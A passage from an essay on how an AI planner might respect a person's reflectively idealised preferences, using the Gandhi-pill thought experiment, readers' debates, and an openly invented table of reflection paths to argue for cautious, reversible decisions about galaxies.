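The middle rule has to compare every proposed change with the Ines who exists now. If each new version only had to satisfy the one before, the rule would permit all seven Armstrongs. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in 2012 by imagining that someone offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. The first pill seems harmless and the money could save many lives, but each pill makes the next one easier to accept. Gandhi would be wise to choose a stopping point beforehand and set a penalty for passing it.

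What counts as "explained" also needs limits. Readers of Armstrong's post discussed an imaginary debate in which the last version of a person must win over the first. When someone asked whether hypnosis would count, the reader who had proposed the debate answered that neither side could use a method that the other, knowing all the facts, would regard as brainwashing. Another reader pointed out that "all the facts" must mean all the morally relevant ones, and that an AI able to pick those out would already have solved much of the problem.

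The rule protects bad values along with good ones. A committed racist might never accept a less racist version of himself, even after patient explanation. Children might veto adulthood if they learned that they would come to care more about work than play. One reader suggested allowing two or three versions between the present person and the one who decides, with the option of changing the number later. That would leave some room for growth, though nobody could justify the particular number chosen.

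The middle rule still seems the safest of these for permanent decisions. It limits what a planner may do in Ines's name, but it doesn't stop her from changing. If she can read, travel and argue for centuries, she may come to want inhabited galaxies herself. A planner who has kept them available can then act on what she actually wants.

### What a planner could still use

Ines's idealised preferences could be indeterminate in some respects and clear in others. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium. Hardly any would torture cats. Doing any of these things would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about almost everything else.

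Suppose an AI could predict 1,000 reasonable paths of reflection for Ines and count how many ended by rejecting each plan. The numbers here are invented:

| Plan | Paths that reject it |
|---|---|
| Fill the galaxies with tortured digital minds | 998 |
| Settle every galaxy now | 610 |
| Leave every galaxy empty forever | 520 |
| Leave most galaxies alone for now and decide later | 90 |

Somebody has to decide which paths are reasonable and how much each counts, but these choices matter much less for some plans than for others. The two dissenting paths would each need more than 499 times the weight of any other path to turn the majority against torture into a majority for it. The majority against leaving every galaxy empty would disappear if the 480 paths that accept that plan counted about 8% more than the rest. The planner can therefore safely rule out torture, but shouldn't tell Ines that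 her idealised self has rejected her nature preserve.

This method finds what Ines would almost always reject, but those things may not be bad. If a man is proud of his cruelty, for example, he might reject mercy on nearly all his paths. Railton accepts that repulsive things may be in some people's interest because of how those people are made, and he thinks it would be wishful thinking to deny it.

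The early part of each path is also more trustworthy than the end. Almost everyone thinks better when rested, unhurried and free from threats, and people can check whether such changes help. A planner can defer much more confidently to an Ines who has had ten quiet years to think than to one who has had a billion years and a new brain.

How much Ines should defer to her later self depends on how settled her values already are. Someone who has barely thought about the galaxies has little to lose by deferring. But if Ines has spent her life protecting wild places and cares about that more than anything, she could lose a great deal. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made this point against the argument that a person gains by deferring if all paths of reflection lead to the same place, and loses nothing if they don't, because every outcome is then equally good. The second half is false for Ines,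 because she already cares which outcome she gets.
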